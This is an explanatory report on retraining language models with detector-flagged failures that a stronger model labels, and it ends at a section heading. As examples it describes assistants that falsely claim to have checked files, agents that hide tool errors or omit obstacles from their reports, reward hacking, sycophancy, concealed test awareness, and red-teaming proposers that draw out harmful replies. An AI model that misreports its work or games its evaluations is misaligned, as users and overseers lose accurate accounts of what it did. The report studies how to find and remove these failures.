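# Retraining language models on failures found by detectors and labelled by a stronger model

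## What is this training loop, and where did it come from?

A language model that handles most requests well can still fail on a small share of them, and those failures are hard to find among thousands of good answers. One method for repairing such a model, called the target model, is a training loop. A detector, an automatic test that takes little compute, scores a large number of the target model's responses for signs of failure. A second and usually stronger model, called the labelling model, judges or rewrites the suspicious responses. Developers train the target model on the result, then repeat the procedure on the retrained model. Each pass through the procedure is called a round.

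Developers assembled this loop from old techniques for training classifiers and newer ones for getting models to criticise their own output. No single paper introduced it, and few experiments test all of its steps together.

### One round, step by step

Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet and asks an assistant whether the totals match last year's report. The assistant's tool for opening files returns an error, but the assistant replies that it has checked the spreadsheet and that the totals match.

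The case is invented, but real agents do much the same. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes an agent whose download tool is unavailable. The agent makes up the file's contents and saves the file locally without reporting that the download failed.

To train this behaviour out, a developer starts with a candidate pool, the set of prompts from which training examples will come. The prompts can come from real users, from staff who try to provoke failures, or from another model that writes them in bulk. OpenAI used all of these for GPT-4's safety training, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). For the spreadsheet failure, the pool needs tasks in which the file opens normally as well as tasks in which it is corrupt, missing or locked, because later steps in the loop can't make up for a lack of broken files.

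The developer then runs the current target model on every prompt, often several times, because sampling is random and the model may respond to the same broken file honestly on one run and falsely on the next. The detector gives each response a score. It might be a small classifier, a language model with a written rubric, or a probe (a simple classifier that takes the target model's internal activations as input). In this example, it could be a judge model that compares the reply with the log of tool calls. Responses that score above a chosen threshold become flagged cases. Every detector misses some failures and flags some acceptable replies, so a flag doesn't prove that a response is a failure.

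The labelling model receives each flagged case with the tool log and instructions on what counts as a failure. It can return a verdict, a ranking of several replies, or a rewrite. In a good rewrite of the spreadsheet reply, the user learns that the file would not open, so the comparison has not been done, and that uploading the file again might help. If the detector flagged a reply about a file that did open, the labelling model should clear the reply.

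Developers then retrain the target model, usually mixing the corrected cases with ordinary training data and with tasks where the file works. The ordinary data is meant to preserve the model's other skills, and the working files to keep it from learning to claim that the file is broken every time. They then sample from the retrained model and repeat the process. The second round may reveal a different failure. For example, the assistant might now admit that the spreadsheet failed to open but claim to have consulted a backup copy that it never looked for.

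### The training methods

The simplest way to retrain is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given responses. Training adjusts the model's weights so that it assigns a higher probability to each successive piece of the desired text. In the spreadsheet case, the developer pairs the original prompt and tool error with the honest rewrite and does not use the false reply.

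Reinforcement learning with a reward model has two stages. First, developers collect rankings of responses and train a reward model to predict, as a single number, how much a labeller would like a response. Then the target model produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI trained GPT-4 this way after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), using an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

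The reward model is only a stand-in for the labeller's judgement, and long training against it can find responses that score well without being good, which is known as reward hacking. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, saw a mild version: over-trained models put boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" into most of their replies to hostile prompts. KL regularisation is the usual brake. It charges the model for drifting away from a reference model, typically the version from before this stage of training, so that training maximises

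average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The KL term is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference, averaged over the trained model's own responses. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started, which limits how much it can change to increase the reward.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It takes pairs, a preferred reply and a rejected one to the same prompt, and minimises

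−log σ( β × [ log(p(preferred) / p_ref(preferred)) − log(p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected)) ] )

where p is a reply's probability under the model in training, p_ref its probability under the reference model, and σ the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training pushes up the quantity in square brackets, which measures how much more the model favours the good reply over the bad one than the reference model did. Only the gap counts. The probability of the honest reply can even fall, so long as that of the false reply falls faster.

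All these methods depend on where the responses came from. Responses sampled from the current target model are on-policy data, and all others are off-policy. A DPO pair from the spreadsheet case mixes the two, since the target model wrote the false claim and the labelling model wrote the correction. One reason to prefer on-policy data is that the reward model then learns from responses like those it has to score. For this reason, Bai and colleagues used the same model to generate response pairs for the reward model and as the starting point for reinforcement learning. They expected the match to hold at least early in training. It weakens as training changes the target model, which is a reason to sample new responses from it.

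### Why developers go looking for failures

The arithmetic is old. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, considered a collection in which 1 text in 1,000 belongs to the class of interest and the budget allows 500 labels. A random sample will usually contain no member of the class at all. (The chance of drawing none is about 61 per cent.)

Developers have to trade the cost of labelling against the number of failures they find. As a made-up example, suppose the false claim about the spreadsheet appears in 1 response in 1,000, so a sample of 100,000 responses contains about 100 failures. Labelling 1,000 responses at random would find about one failure. Having the labelling model check all 100,000 could find nearly all of them, but would cost 100 times as much. If a detector instead flags 1,000 responses, 80 of which are real failures, the developer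 gets 80 corrections for the cost of 1,000 labels plus the small cost of running the detector, but misses about 20 failures without knowing it.

The random sample is still useful because it gives an unbiased estimate of how common the failure is, which the flagged cases can't provide because the detector chose them. The case for the detector also depends on labels being expensive. If the labelling model is cheap and the responses are short, labelling everything is simpler and includes failures the detector would miss. Labelling everything is less attractive when each case is a long record of tool calls that a strong model must read carefully, or when people have to check the labels.

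Developers repeat the search because failures change as the model changes. OpenAI reports that in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, its model GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, though fewer flags need not mean proportionally fewer failures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's account that the successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. This omission is close to the spreadsheet failure, and a training set built only from the older model's mistakes would probably have contained too few examples of it.

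### Where the loop came from

Active learning means choosing which items to label instead of taking them as they come. In pool-based active learning, a program scores a fixed collection of unlabelled items, asks a teacher to label the most informative ones, retrains, and scores the collection again. Lewis and Gale, at AT&T Bell Laboratories, treated the items the current classifier was least certain about as the most informative. They started with three positive examples of a news category and ran 249 iterations of four labels each on some 319,000 Associated Press headlines. Their method needed up to 500 times fewer labels than random sampling to reach a given level of accuracy. They simulated the teacher by looking up keywords that the agency had already assigned, which produced some errors, such as labelling an obituary of an ornithologist named James Bond as a story about bonds.

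Lewis and Gale also tested labelling the examples that the classifier rated most likely to belong to the class. They warned that this policy works worse as the classifier improves and tends to pick near-duplicates. A loop that flags the responses with the highest failure scores follows the same policy. The policy suits the loop better, because the loop is meant to collect failures for the target model to learn from, whereas Lewis and Gale wanted to improve the classifier. But the loop can still collect near-duplicates, since a detector that gives high scores to one phrasing of the false spreadsheet claim can fill a whole round with it.

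Computer vision developed a similar loop separately. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) traces it to Sung and Poggio's work in the mid-1990s on finding faces in photographs. A system that scans an image for faces processes far more background than faces; in some later systems the ratio reached 100,000 to one. Sung and Poggio therefore used a procedure now called hard-example mining. They trained the system with a small random set of background patches, collected the patches that it mistook for faces, added those to the training set and trained again. Later researchers proved that, for support vector machines, a form of this procedure reaches the same solution as training on the full dataset. Shrivastava and colleagues note that for other models people usually ran it only once and had no such proof.

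In hard-example mining, the photographs already had labels, so the program could check its answers against them to find the wrong ones. The language-model loop lacks these labels, so it uses a detector to guess where the errors are.

Taneja and Goel (2024), in *Can Active Label Correction Improve LLM-based Modular AI Systems?*, give a recent example of such guessing. They had GPT-3.5 label three datasets, trained a small model on those labels, and flagged the labels to which the small model assigned the lowest probability. People corrected the flagged labels, and the cycle repeated. With some automatic correction and filtering added, the small models did as well as models trained on clean labels, and people had to check 17 to 24 per cent fewer examples than GPT-3.5 had mislabelled. Like the loop in this report, the method repeatedly detects and corrects errors, but a person rather than a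 stronger model corrects them, and the errors are wrong labels, not bad behaviour by the model in training.

A training loop can also select a model's best examples. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model write instructions to fit about 502,000 passages of web text, rate each pair on a five-point scale, and train on the best, for two rounds. Their strictest cutoff kept about 42,000 pairs. Training on the unfiltered pairs did not improve the model's ability to follow instructions. Like a failure-driven loop, this one scores, selects and retrains, but it discards the poor examples instead of sending them for correction.

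The correcting step draws most on *Constitutional AI*, a method Bai and colleagues developed at the AI company Anthropic in 2022. They asked a model for help with something harmful, then asked it to criticise its own reply under a written principle and rewrite the reply to address the criticism. In their example, a user wants to break into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommends an app, then notes that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and finally rewrites its reply to advise against it. They ran four rounds of criticism and revision for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing at random from 16 principles, and ran SFT on the revisions mixed with ordinary helpful answers. A second stage used a model's choices between pairs of replies to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, and neither stage used human labels for harmfulness.

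The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original replies. For large models, asking directly for a revision without a critique made no noticeable difference to the harmlessness scores. The procedure had no detector, and every prompt went through all four revisions. This made sense because crowdworkers had written many of the prompts to bait a model into harmful answers, and a model had generated the rest from examples.

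The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes a process OpenAI added to target closed-domain hallucinations, which are details a model makes up when it should rely only on the text it was given. GPT-4 first answered a prompt. OpenAI then gave it the prompt and the answer and told it to list every hallucination. If the list was empty, the process moved on to the next prompt. Otherwise, GPT-4 rewrote the answer without the listed hallucinations and checked the new version, repeating this up to five times. When a rewrite passed, OpenAI added the original and the rewrite as a pair to the reward model's training data.

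This method combines detection, correction and retraining, with the same model in every role. A hallucination that GPT-4 could not recognise would pass the first check, and one that it introduced while rewriting could pass the second. The process also repeats within a single answer, before any retraining. OpenAI reports that its measures against hallucination raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from about 30 to about 60 per cent. Those measures also included comparisons labelled for the purpose and real conversations that users had flagged as false, so the figure does not show how much self-correction contributed.

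By 2026 the combination was common enough to serve as a baseline. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) describe the traditional cycle as manual, with a person spotting a problem, defining the right behaviour, building a dataset and fine-tuning, often several times. They built an AI agent to take over this work and compared it with a fixed recipe that runs one round of the loop without adapting. The recipe generates ten times as many prompts as training needs, keeps the tenth that draw the worst responses from the target model, rewrites those responses and runs supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In their test on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), the recipe did not bring the failure rate below their 5 per cent target.

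## How do detectors pick out likely failures, and what do they miss?

A method that keeps the worst tenth of a model's responses needs a way to identify them and a pool of prompts that provoke bad responses.

### Where the candidates come from

User traffic shows how people use the model, so the failure rate in a random sample of it estimates the rate in real use. But most traffic is harmless, and a sample will contain few examples of failures that users seldom trigger. Existing datasets cost little and often come with labels, but their writers had older models in mind and may have targeted weaknesses the current model no longer has.

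A third source is a model that learns to write prompts on which the target model fails. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) describe one such method, ReverseGen, in *Forewarned is Forearmed*. They first fine-tune a proposer model to write more prompts like those in a small starting set. The target model answers each new prompt, and a scorer marks the answer as a failure or a success. They then train the proposer with DPO on pairs of prompts, with the prompt that caused a failure preferred over one that did not. The cycle repeats with new prompts from the improved proposer.

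The method finds failures quickly in a weakly defended model. Before any training on failures, a proposer with 3 billion parameters drew harmful responses from the chat model Vicuna-7b with 6.7 per cent of its prompts. That share rose to 19.8, 32.8 and 56.7 per cent after one, two and three rounds of training. Llama-2-7b-chat gave harmful responses less often, and the same proposer's success rate against it rose from 0.5 to 10.4 per cent.

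A proposer can also keep reusing one kind of prompt that works. ReverseGen removes near-duplicates before each round to prevent this, with mixed results. When a Llama-2-7b proposer attacked Llama-2-7b-chat, the prompts became less similar to one another, but their novelty score relative to earlier training prompts fell from 35 to 2.

ReverseGen keeps the target model fixed while the proposer trains, so it covers only the search for failures and a single retraining at the end. In the safety experiment, the target model wrote its own corrections after an instruction to answer safely, so no stronger model was used. A proposer's success rate doesn't measure how often users will encounter the failure, because users don't write prompts to cause it.

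### Detectors that read the output

A safety classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to grade text as acceptable or harmful. ReverseGen's safety experiment used one called Llama Guard 2. Another, which accompanies the StrongREJECT set of harmful questions, gives each response one of five grades from 0 to 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) counts a grade of 0.75 or more as harmful. Classifiers like these take little compute and work well on the kinds of harm in their training data. But they would grade the false claim about the spreadsheet as acceptable, because "the totals match" looks harmless to anyone who has not seen the tool log.

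Developers who have already trained a reward model can flag the responses that score below some cutoff. One cutoff for all prompts is hard to justify, however. A reward model r usually learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt x, by fitting

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

When a reward model is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, only the difference between the two scores affects the fit. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt would leave the fit unchanged, so a score of 2 might be good for one prompt and poor for another. Instead of using one cutoff for all prompts, a developer can sample several responses to each prompt and flag those that score far below the best, but this misses prompts on which every response fails. If the reward model was already used to train the target model, the remaining failures will tend to score well, because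 that training pushed the target model towards high scores.

A judge model with a written rubric is the most flexible detector, because a developer can define a new failure in a sentence and give the judge the tool log or source document along with the response. Angell and colleagues used the open model GPT-OSS-120B to detect sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts. It scored each response from 0 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. They counted a response only if both scores reached 50, which keeps out gibberish. A judge costs more per response than a small classifier, and its scores can change with the wording of the rubric.

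Uncertainty measures need neither labels nor a rubric. The developer samples several responses to one prompt and checks whether they agree. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) scores an answer by the share of samples that reach the same final answer. ReverseGen's experiment on honesty used entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is zero when the model always gives the same answer and grows as its answers spread out. Vicuna-7b chose each of the five options at least once in ten attempts at a question about average years of schooling in Africa.

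Detectors that measure agreement between samples miss errors the model makes consistently. If an assistant falsely claims on every run that it checked the spreadsheet, it gets a perfect agreement score. Xu and colleagues try to catch such errors by measuring how far each prompt is, in the target model's internal representation, from the nearest prompt for which an annotator has already confirmed the model's preferred answer. The annotator then reviews the model's confident answers to the most distant prompts. This method relies on their hypothesis that confident errors occur mostly on unfamiliar problems, which seems more plausible for mathematics than for an assistant's habit of covering up tool errors.

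### Detectors that read activations

In its simplest form, an activation probe gives the score

σ( w · a + b )

where a is the list of activations at one layer (the numbers that the target model computes there as it reads or writes), and w and b are weights fitted to labelled examples. A still simpler way to get a direction like w is to average the activations over responses that show a trait, average them over responses that don't, and subtract. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply this to character traits such as sycophancy. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the procedure needs only a plain description of the trait to start from. Developers can then monitor the trait by measuring how far a response's activations point along the vector.

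Some signals need no fitting. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked out single neurons in open models by looking at the passages that activate them most. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They could therefore be used for a new failure that has no labelled examples yet.

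The main reason to read activations is that the text may not show the failure. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model to turn an activation into a written description and a second to rebuild the activation from that description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes recognised it was being tested without saying so. If a model responds well only because it recognised a test, a judge reading the response has nothing to flag. The descriptions may still be wrong, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true explanations.

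Some of the monitors that Anthropic runs in production now use tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team has turned towards near-term safety work partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems that way. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. These doubts are a reason to run a probe alongside a judge in a training loop, rather than in place of one.

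A probe can also go out of date, because retraining changes the activations it reads. The direction a probe looks for in those activations may last longer. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors taken from early versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B could still steer the finished model's behaviour. Steering is a different task from detection, so a developer would still have to test the old vector as a detector after each round of retraining.

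### Scoring training data by its expected effect

Persona vectors can also screen the training data itself, before anyone trains on it. The score, called the projection difference, is

v · [ a(x, y) − a(x, y′) ]

where v is the persona vector, y the response in the training set, y′ the response that the target model would give to the same prompt, and a the activations for each. A large positive score means that the training response shows more of the trait than the model's own response does, so training on it should push the model towards the trait.

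*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) shows how this shortcut relates to a slower standard method, the influence function. An influence function estimates how a behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. It combines the gradient of the behaviour, the gradient of the loss on the example, and the inverse of a very large matrix of second derivatives. Kowal and colleagues replaced the behaviour with the strength of a concept such as "evil" in the activations. They then replaced both the large matrix and a second matrix, which links the activations on different inputs, with the identity matrix. The result is roughly proportional to the projection difference. In their timings, scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with influence functions, 142 with the projection difference, and 57 with a version that leaves out y′ and so doesn't measure whether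 the model already behaves that way.

The researchers tested the scores by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless examples and half bad ones, such as poor medical advice or insecure code. They removed the examples with the highest scores, retrained, and had a judge model rate how evil the retrained model was. The trait fell substantially on every dataset. Their full method did best, and the shortcuts matched ordinary influence functions in many settings. But bad examples are far easier to find when they make up half of a dataset than when they make up one in a hundred examples.

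The approach failed on a trait that no single example displays. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects. For OLMo-3-7B, the rate rose from 12 to 32 per cent during DPO. A search of the roughly 260,000 training pairs found only 11 in which a user corrected a fact, and the model did not give in to a false correction in any of them. Removing up to 60,000 pairs with a probe-based method made little difference, although the same method works on other behaviours.

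The sycophancy came from the contrast between the models that wrote the responses. In the half of the data that had most of the effect, a large model wrote every preferred response and a small one wrote every rejected response, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on that half gave a sycophancy rate of 35 per cent. With the labels swapped, so that the small model's responses were preferred, the rate was 0.6 per cent. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also reports that few examples look sycophantic on their own and that filtering did not help. A detector that scores cases one at a time can't find this kind of failure at any threshold, so developers have to test the trained model for it.

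### How many flags are real failures

For failures that do show up in single cases, a detector's value depends on how common the failures are and on its true and false positive rates. For example, in a pool of 100,000 candidates with 1,000 failures, a detector with a true positive rate of 74 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent would flag 740 failures and 4,950 of the 99,000 acceptable cases. The labelling model would then receive 5,690 cases, of which 13 per cent are real failures, and 260 failures would remain unflagged.

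To get the general formula, let π be the share of candidates that are failures, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. Out of N candidates, the detector flags πtN failures and (1 − π)fN acceptable cases. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels:

precision = πt / ( πt + (1 − π)f )

The ratio of real failures to false alarms equals π/(1 − π) multiplied by t/f, where π is the proportion of cases that are failures, t is the true positive rate and f is the false positive rate. Here that is 1/99 × 14.8, or about three failures for every twenty false alarms. Halving the false positive rate would double this ratio, while raising the true positive rate to 100 per cent would increase it by only about a third.

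A precision of 13 per cent is low but still useful, because the developer needs about 8 labels to find each failure, against 100 with random sampling. Precision falls as retraining removes failures, though. If retraining cut the failures from 1,000 to 100 and the detector's error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to 1.5 per cent. Taneja and Goel expected a similar decline as fewer wrong labels remained to correct, and suggested measuring precision on each batch and flagging fewer cases when it drops.

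A developer can also move the threshold. In the table below, the middle row repeats the earlier example, and the other two rows use made-up but plausible rates for the same detector.

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Cases flagged | Real failures among them | Precision | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 1% | 1,490 | 500 | 34% | 500 |
| Middle | 74% | 5% | 5,690 | 740 | 13% | 260 |
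| Loose | 90% | 20% | 20,700 | 900 | 4% | 100 |

Going from strict to middle takes about 18 labels for each extra failure, while going from middle to loose takes about 94, nearly as many as random sampling from the original pool. A second detector may be a better use of the money if it misses different cases. Two detectors with the middle row's rates and fully independent errors would together flag 93 per cent of the failures and just under 10 per cent of the acceptable cases. Real detectors miss some of the same failures, particularly two judges that read the same text, so the actual gain would be smaller.

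Using a pool with more failures in it can raise precision more than using a better detector. With the same error rates, precision is 95 per cent if 57 per cent of the candidates fail, as with ReverseGen's third-round prompts for Vicuna-7b.

None of these figures tell the developer how many failures the detector has missed, because in practice nobody knows π or t in advance. Checking a random sample of the unflagged cases gives some idea. In the example, 94,310 cases are unflagged and 260 of them, or 0.276 per cent, are failures. The chance that a random sample of n cases contains none is about (1 − 0.00276)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives

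n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.00276) ≈ 1,085

An audit of about 1,100 cases thus has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missed failure, and adds about a fifth to the labelling bill. On average it will include three, which is enough to show that the detector misses some failures, and perhaps in what kind of response, but too few to estimate the total well. Estimating it to within roughly a quarter would require finding about 16 missed failures, which takes some 5,800 labels, more than the detector's flags needed. An audit of 1,100 that finds nothing is also weak reassurance, since that result is compatible with up to about 260 failures in the unflagged pool.

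The calculation assumes that the labelling model can identify the failures it is given, and a larger sample doesn't help with a kind of failure that it can't identify. The missed quarter of failures will also tend to be the ones that look most like good answers, rather than a random sample, and these can persist through later rounds.

### Does targeted selection beat random selection?

Finding more failures per label does not guarantee a better model after training. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (Margatina and Aletras, 2023) lists studies in which active learning failed to beat random selection. In one, Karamcheti and colleagues tried eight active learning methods on answering questions about images, and none did better than random selection. The methods kept choosing collective outliers, which are groups of examples that resemble one another but differ from the rest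 of the data. Snijders and colleagues found the same problem in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. When they removed the hardest-to-learn examples from the pool, selection by uncertainty matched random selection and then overtook it.

A failure detector can also give a high score to a garbled question, or one with no correct answer, because every response to it will be bad. The labelling model can't write a good correction for such a question. ReverseGen uses GPT-4o-mini to remove invalid prompts, partly for this reason. Selection methods that favour varied batches also help.

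Margatina and Aletras's survey also cites Ein-Dor and colleagues, who found that active learning did beat random selection where the classes were most unbalanced. Rare failures are an extreme case of that imbalance. The survey also cites Lowell and colleagues, who found that data selected with one model can be poor training data for a model from another family, so flagged cases may be less useful after a developer changes the base model. Margatina and Aletras add that most such experiments are simulations on datasets that already have labels, which they think may understate what active learning can do on real data.

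In comparisons using recent language models, targeted selection has generally done better than random selection, but not in every test. Xu and colleagues started from a model that solved 23.5 per cent of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test. After four rounds it reached 34.6 per cent with random selection, 36.6 per cent with selection by entropy, and 39.4 per cent with entropy combined with another measure of certainty. Their own method reached 43.6 per cent, but it also trained on extra examples that the model had labelled itself, so not all of the gain came from selection. On the harder MATH test, random selection was slightly ahead of the three simpler targeted methods after the first round, and well ahead of Xu and colleagues' method.

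ReverseGen offers a cleaner comparison because it also trained target models on prompts from a proposer that had not learned to cause failures. In the safety experiment, Vicuna-7b originally gave harmful responses to an average of 10.9 per cent of prompts across three test sets. Training on untargeted prompts cut this to about 2.2 per cent, and training on targeted prompts cut it to between 0.7 and 0.8 per cent, depending on the proposer. Most of the improvement therefore came without targeting. In mathematics, the model trained on targeted prompts scored slightly lower on GSM8K (80.9 against 81.4 per cent) and slightly higher on a more adversarial version of it (59.3 against 59.0), but these differences are too small to mean much. Targeting added little because the target model already failed a fifth of the GSM8K problems, so ordinary prompts were enough to find many failures.

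### Failures too rare to sample

Sometimes the target model produces a failure so rarely that the pool contains no examples for a detector to flag. Developers often sample one response per prompt, which can miss many failures. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions from StrongREJECT to five safety-trained models, without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely response was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the questions. With 10,000 random samples per question, it gave at least one harmful response to 74 per cent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6 per cent but rose to 63.9 per cent, so testing one response per question did not show that it and Llama-3.1-8B differed in safety.

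The measure is very sensitive to mistakes by the classifier. If the classifier wrongly graded 1 acceptable response in 10,000 as harmful, then 63 per cent of questions whose 10,000 sampled responses were all acceptable would appear to have a harmful one. Olmo-3-7B's lower figure suggests that the classifier errs less often than that, at least on that model's responses, but the exact percentages are still somewhat uncertain.

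Taking 10,000 samples for every prompt is too expensive for routine use. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, which draws from a different model that fails more often and then corrects for the difference. They make the unsafe model by adding a "harmfulness" direction to the target model's activations, built from averages in much the same way as a persona vector. They also mix its predictions with the target model's, or switch back to the target model after the first few words, so that the two don't drift too far apart. With k responses from the unsafe model, the estimated probability of harm is

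(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, p is the response's probability under the target model and q its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose the unsafe model gives 50 harmful responses in 500 samples, and each is 1,000 times likelier under the unsafe model than under the target model. Each then counts as a thousandth, and the estimate is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 responses to see even one. In their tests the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

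This method needs access to the target model's weights, and it inherits the classifier's errors. The harmful responses it collects come from the altered model, so they are off-policy as training data for the target model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the target model. They pause partway through the responses and use the model's internal representations to judge which beginnings are most likely to end in a failure, then give those more of the budget.

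Sampling the same prompt many times can miss failures that a different wording would reveal. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword each question 25 times without trying to trick the target model. One question asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and Phi-4's estimated chance of responding harmfully was about 1 in a million. When the question asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", the estimate was 19 per cent. Ten thousand samples of the original wording would have had about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the failure, while a dozen samples of the new wording would probably have revealed it.

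## How does a stronger model label flagged cases, and what errors does it pass on?

The labelling model has to turn each flagged response into training data for the target model, and the kind of label it returns limits which training methods the developer can use.

### Four kinds of label for one case

Suppose that, in the earlier example of the false claim about the spreadsheet, the file never opened because it needed a password. The labelling model needs the request, the reply, the tool log and instructions. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) built their labelling prompts from a description of the task, the end user's principles for judging, and a few worked examples. Here the main principle could be that a reply fails if it reports an action that, according to the log, did not happen. The examples should include close calls, such as a file that opened on the second attempt.

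The simplest label is a verdict, such as "Failure. The reply reports a comparison, but the file never opened." A developer can use verdicts to drop bad responses from an SFT dataset, to retrain the detector, or as the reward in reinforcement learning. The instructions should allow "cannot tell" as an answer so that the labelling model doesn't have to guess when the log is incomplete. A verdict takes little work to produce, but it doesn't give the target model an example of a good reply.

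To get a ranking, the developer samples more replies to the same prompt. One might admit that the file would not open, another might admit it and ask for the password, and a third might say that the totals probably match. The labelling model ranks them, and each pair taken from the ranking can train a reward model or serve as a DPO pair. The developer has to specify in the instructions which qualities matter most, or a long, friendly, false reply may rank above a short, honest one. Some reply always ranks first, even if every sampled reply falsely claims to have read the file. Training will then favour the least bad of the false replies, so it makes sense to ask for a verdict on the top reply too.

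The developer can ask the labelling model for a critique and a rewrite, the form that *Constitutional AI* used. The prompt asks it to point to the false sentence, cite the line of the log that contradicts it, and change only what is wrong. The rewrite keeps most of the target model's wording, so it differs from the original mainly in the false claim. The developer can run SFT on the rewrite or pair it with the original for DPO.

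To write a fresh demonstration, the labelling model answers the prompt without seeing the flagged reply. This suits replies too muddled to repair, and the target model is usually trained on the demonstrations with SFT. But a demonstration differs from the target model's reply in tone, length and layout as well as in honesty, and the target model learns all of these. DPO pairs whose two replies come from different models can be worse, as the earlier example of sycophancy learned from harmless-looking pairs showed.

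The labelling model must also work with the same information as the target model. If it has the password and can open the spreadsheet, it may correctly write, "The totals differ by £312." Training on that label would teach the target model, which can't open the file, to state a figure it has no way of knowing, which is the failure the training was meant to remove.

### TS-Align: a small scorer and a larger teacher

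In *TS-Align*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested a loop that splits the judging between a small model and a large one. The target model was Alpaca-7B. The "student" was a reward model with about 370 million parameters, already trained on 40,000 human preference pairs. The "teacher" was UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model.

Each round begins with 30,000 prompts from public datasets. The target model generates 16 responses to each, or about 480,000. The student scores every response and keeps the highest- and lowest-scoring ones for each prompt. The teacher then scores only those two, an eighth of the responses, and swaps them if its scores reverse their order. The resulting pairs train the target model with DPO, plus a small SFT term on the preferred responses.

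The same pairs also train the student, with the loss

max(0, s⁻ − s⁺ + 0.1)

where s⁺ and s⁻ are its scores for the responses that the teacher preferred and rejected. The loss is zero once the preferred response scores at least 0.1 higher. To keep the student from forgetting what it learned earlier, Zhang and colleagues retrained it on the human pairs and on the pairs from every round so far. The next round uses the new target model and the new student.

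They ran two rounds and had GPT-4-Turbo compare the results with the original Alpaca-7B on seven test sets.

| Who chose the training pairs | Win rate after round 1 | Win rate after round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Student alone, never updated | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| Student, then teacher (TS-Align) | 65.7% | 69.7% |
| Teacher alone | 67.6% | 72.1% |

By the second round, having the teacher check an eighth of the responses had closed a little over half the gap between the student and the teacher. At the speeds that Zhang and colleagues measured, TS-Align saves roughly a quarter of the time the teacher would take to score everything, because the student is only about 1.6 times as fast as the teacher. The saving is larger when the labelling model is slower, and would be about 85 per cent with GPT-3.5-turbo, which handled about one item every two seconds.

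TS-Align covers more of the loop than most experiments because it samples responses, scores and labels them, retrains the model, and repeats. But its student model picks the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses to every prompt, even when all 16 are fine, so it doesn't specifically detect failures.

The experiment also shows how a labelling model can pass on a weakness. UltraRM had not been trained to prefer harmless responses, and on a test of human preferences about harmful requests it agreed with people only 39.4 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. The student's score on that test fell from 57.1 per cent to 54.9 and then 48.6 per cent over two rounds of learning from the teacher. Its average on helpfulness tests rose from 54.8 to 61.1 per cent over the same rounds.

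Zhang and colleagues then used the student to train a different model, Mistral-7B. Training with the final student gave Mistral-7B a slightly higher average win rate than training with the original student (70.4 against 69.6 per cent), but a lower win rate on harmful requests (60.4 against 65.9 per cent). A developer who looked only at the average would have concluded that the teacher had improved the student.

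### Sending some cases to people

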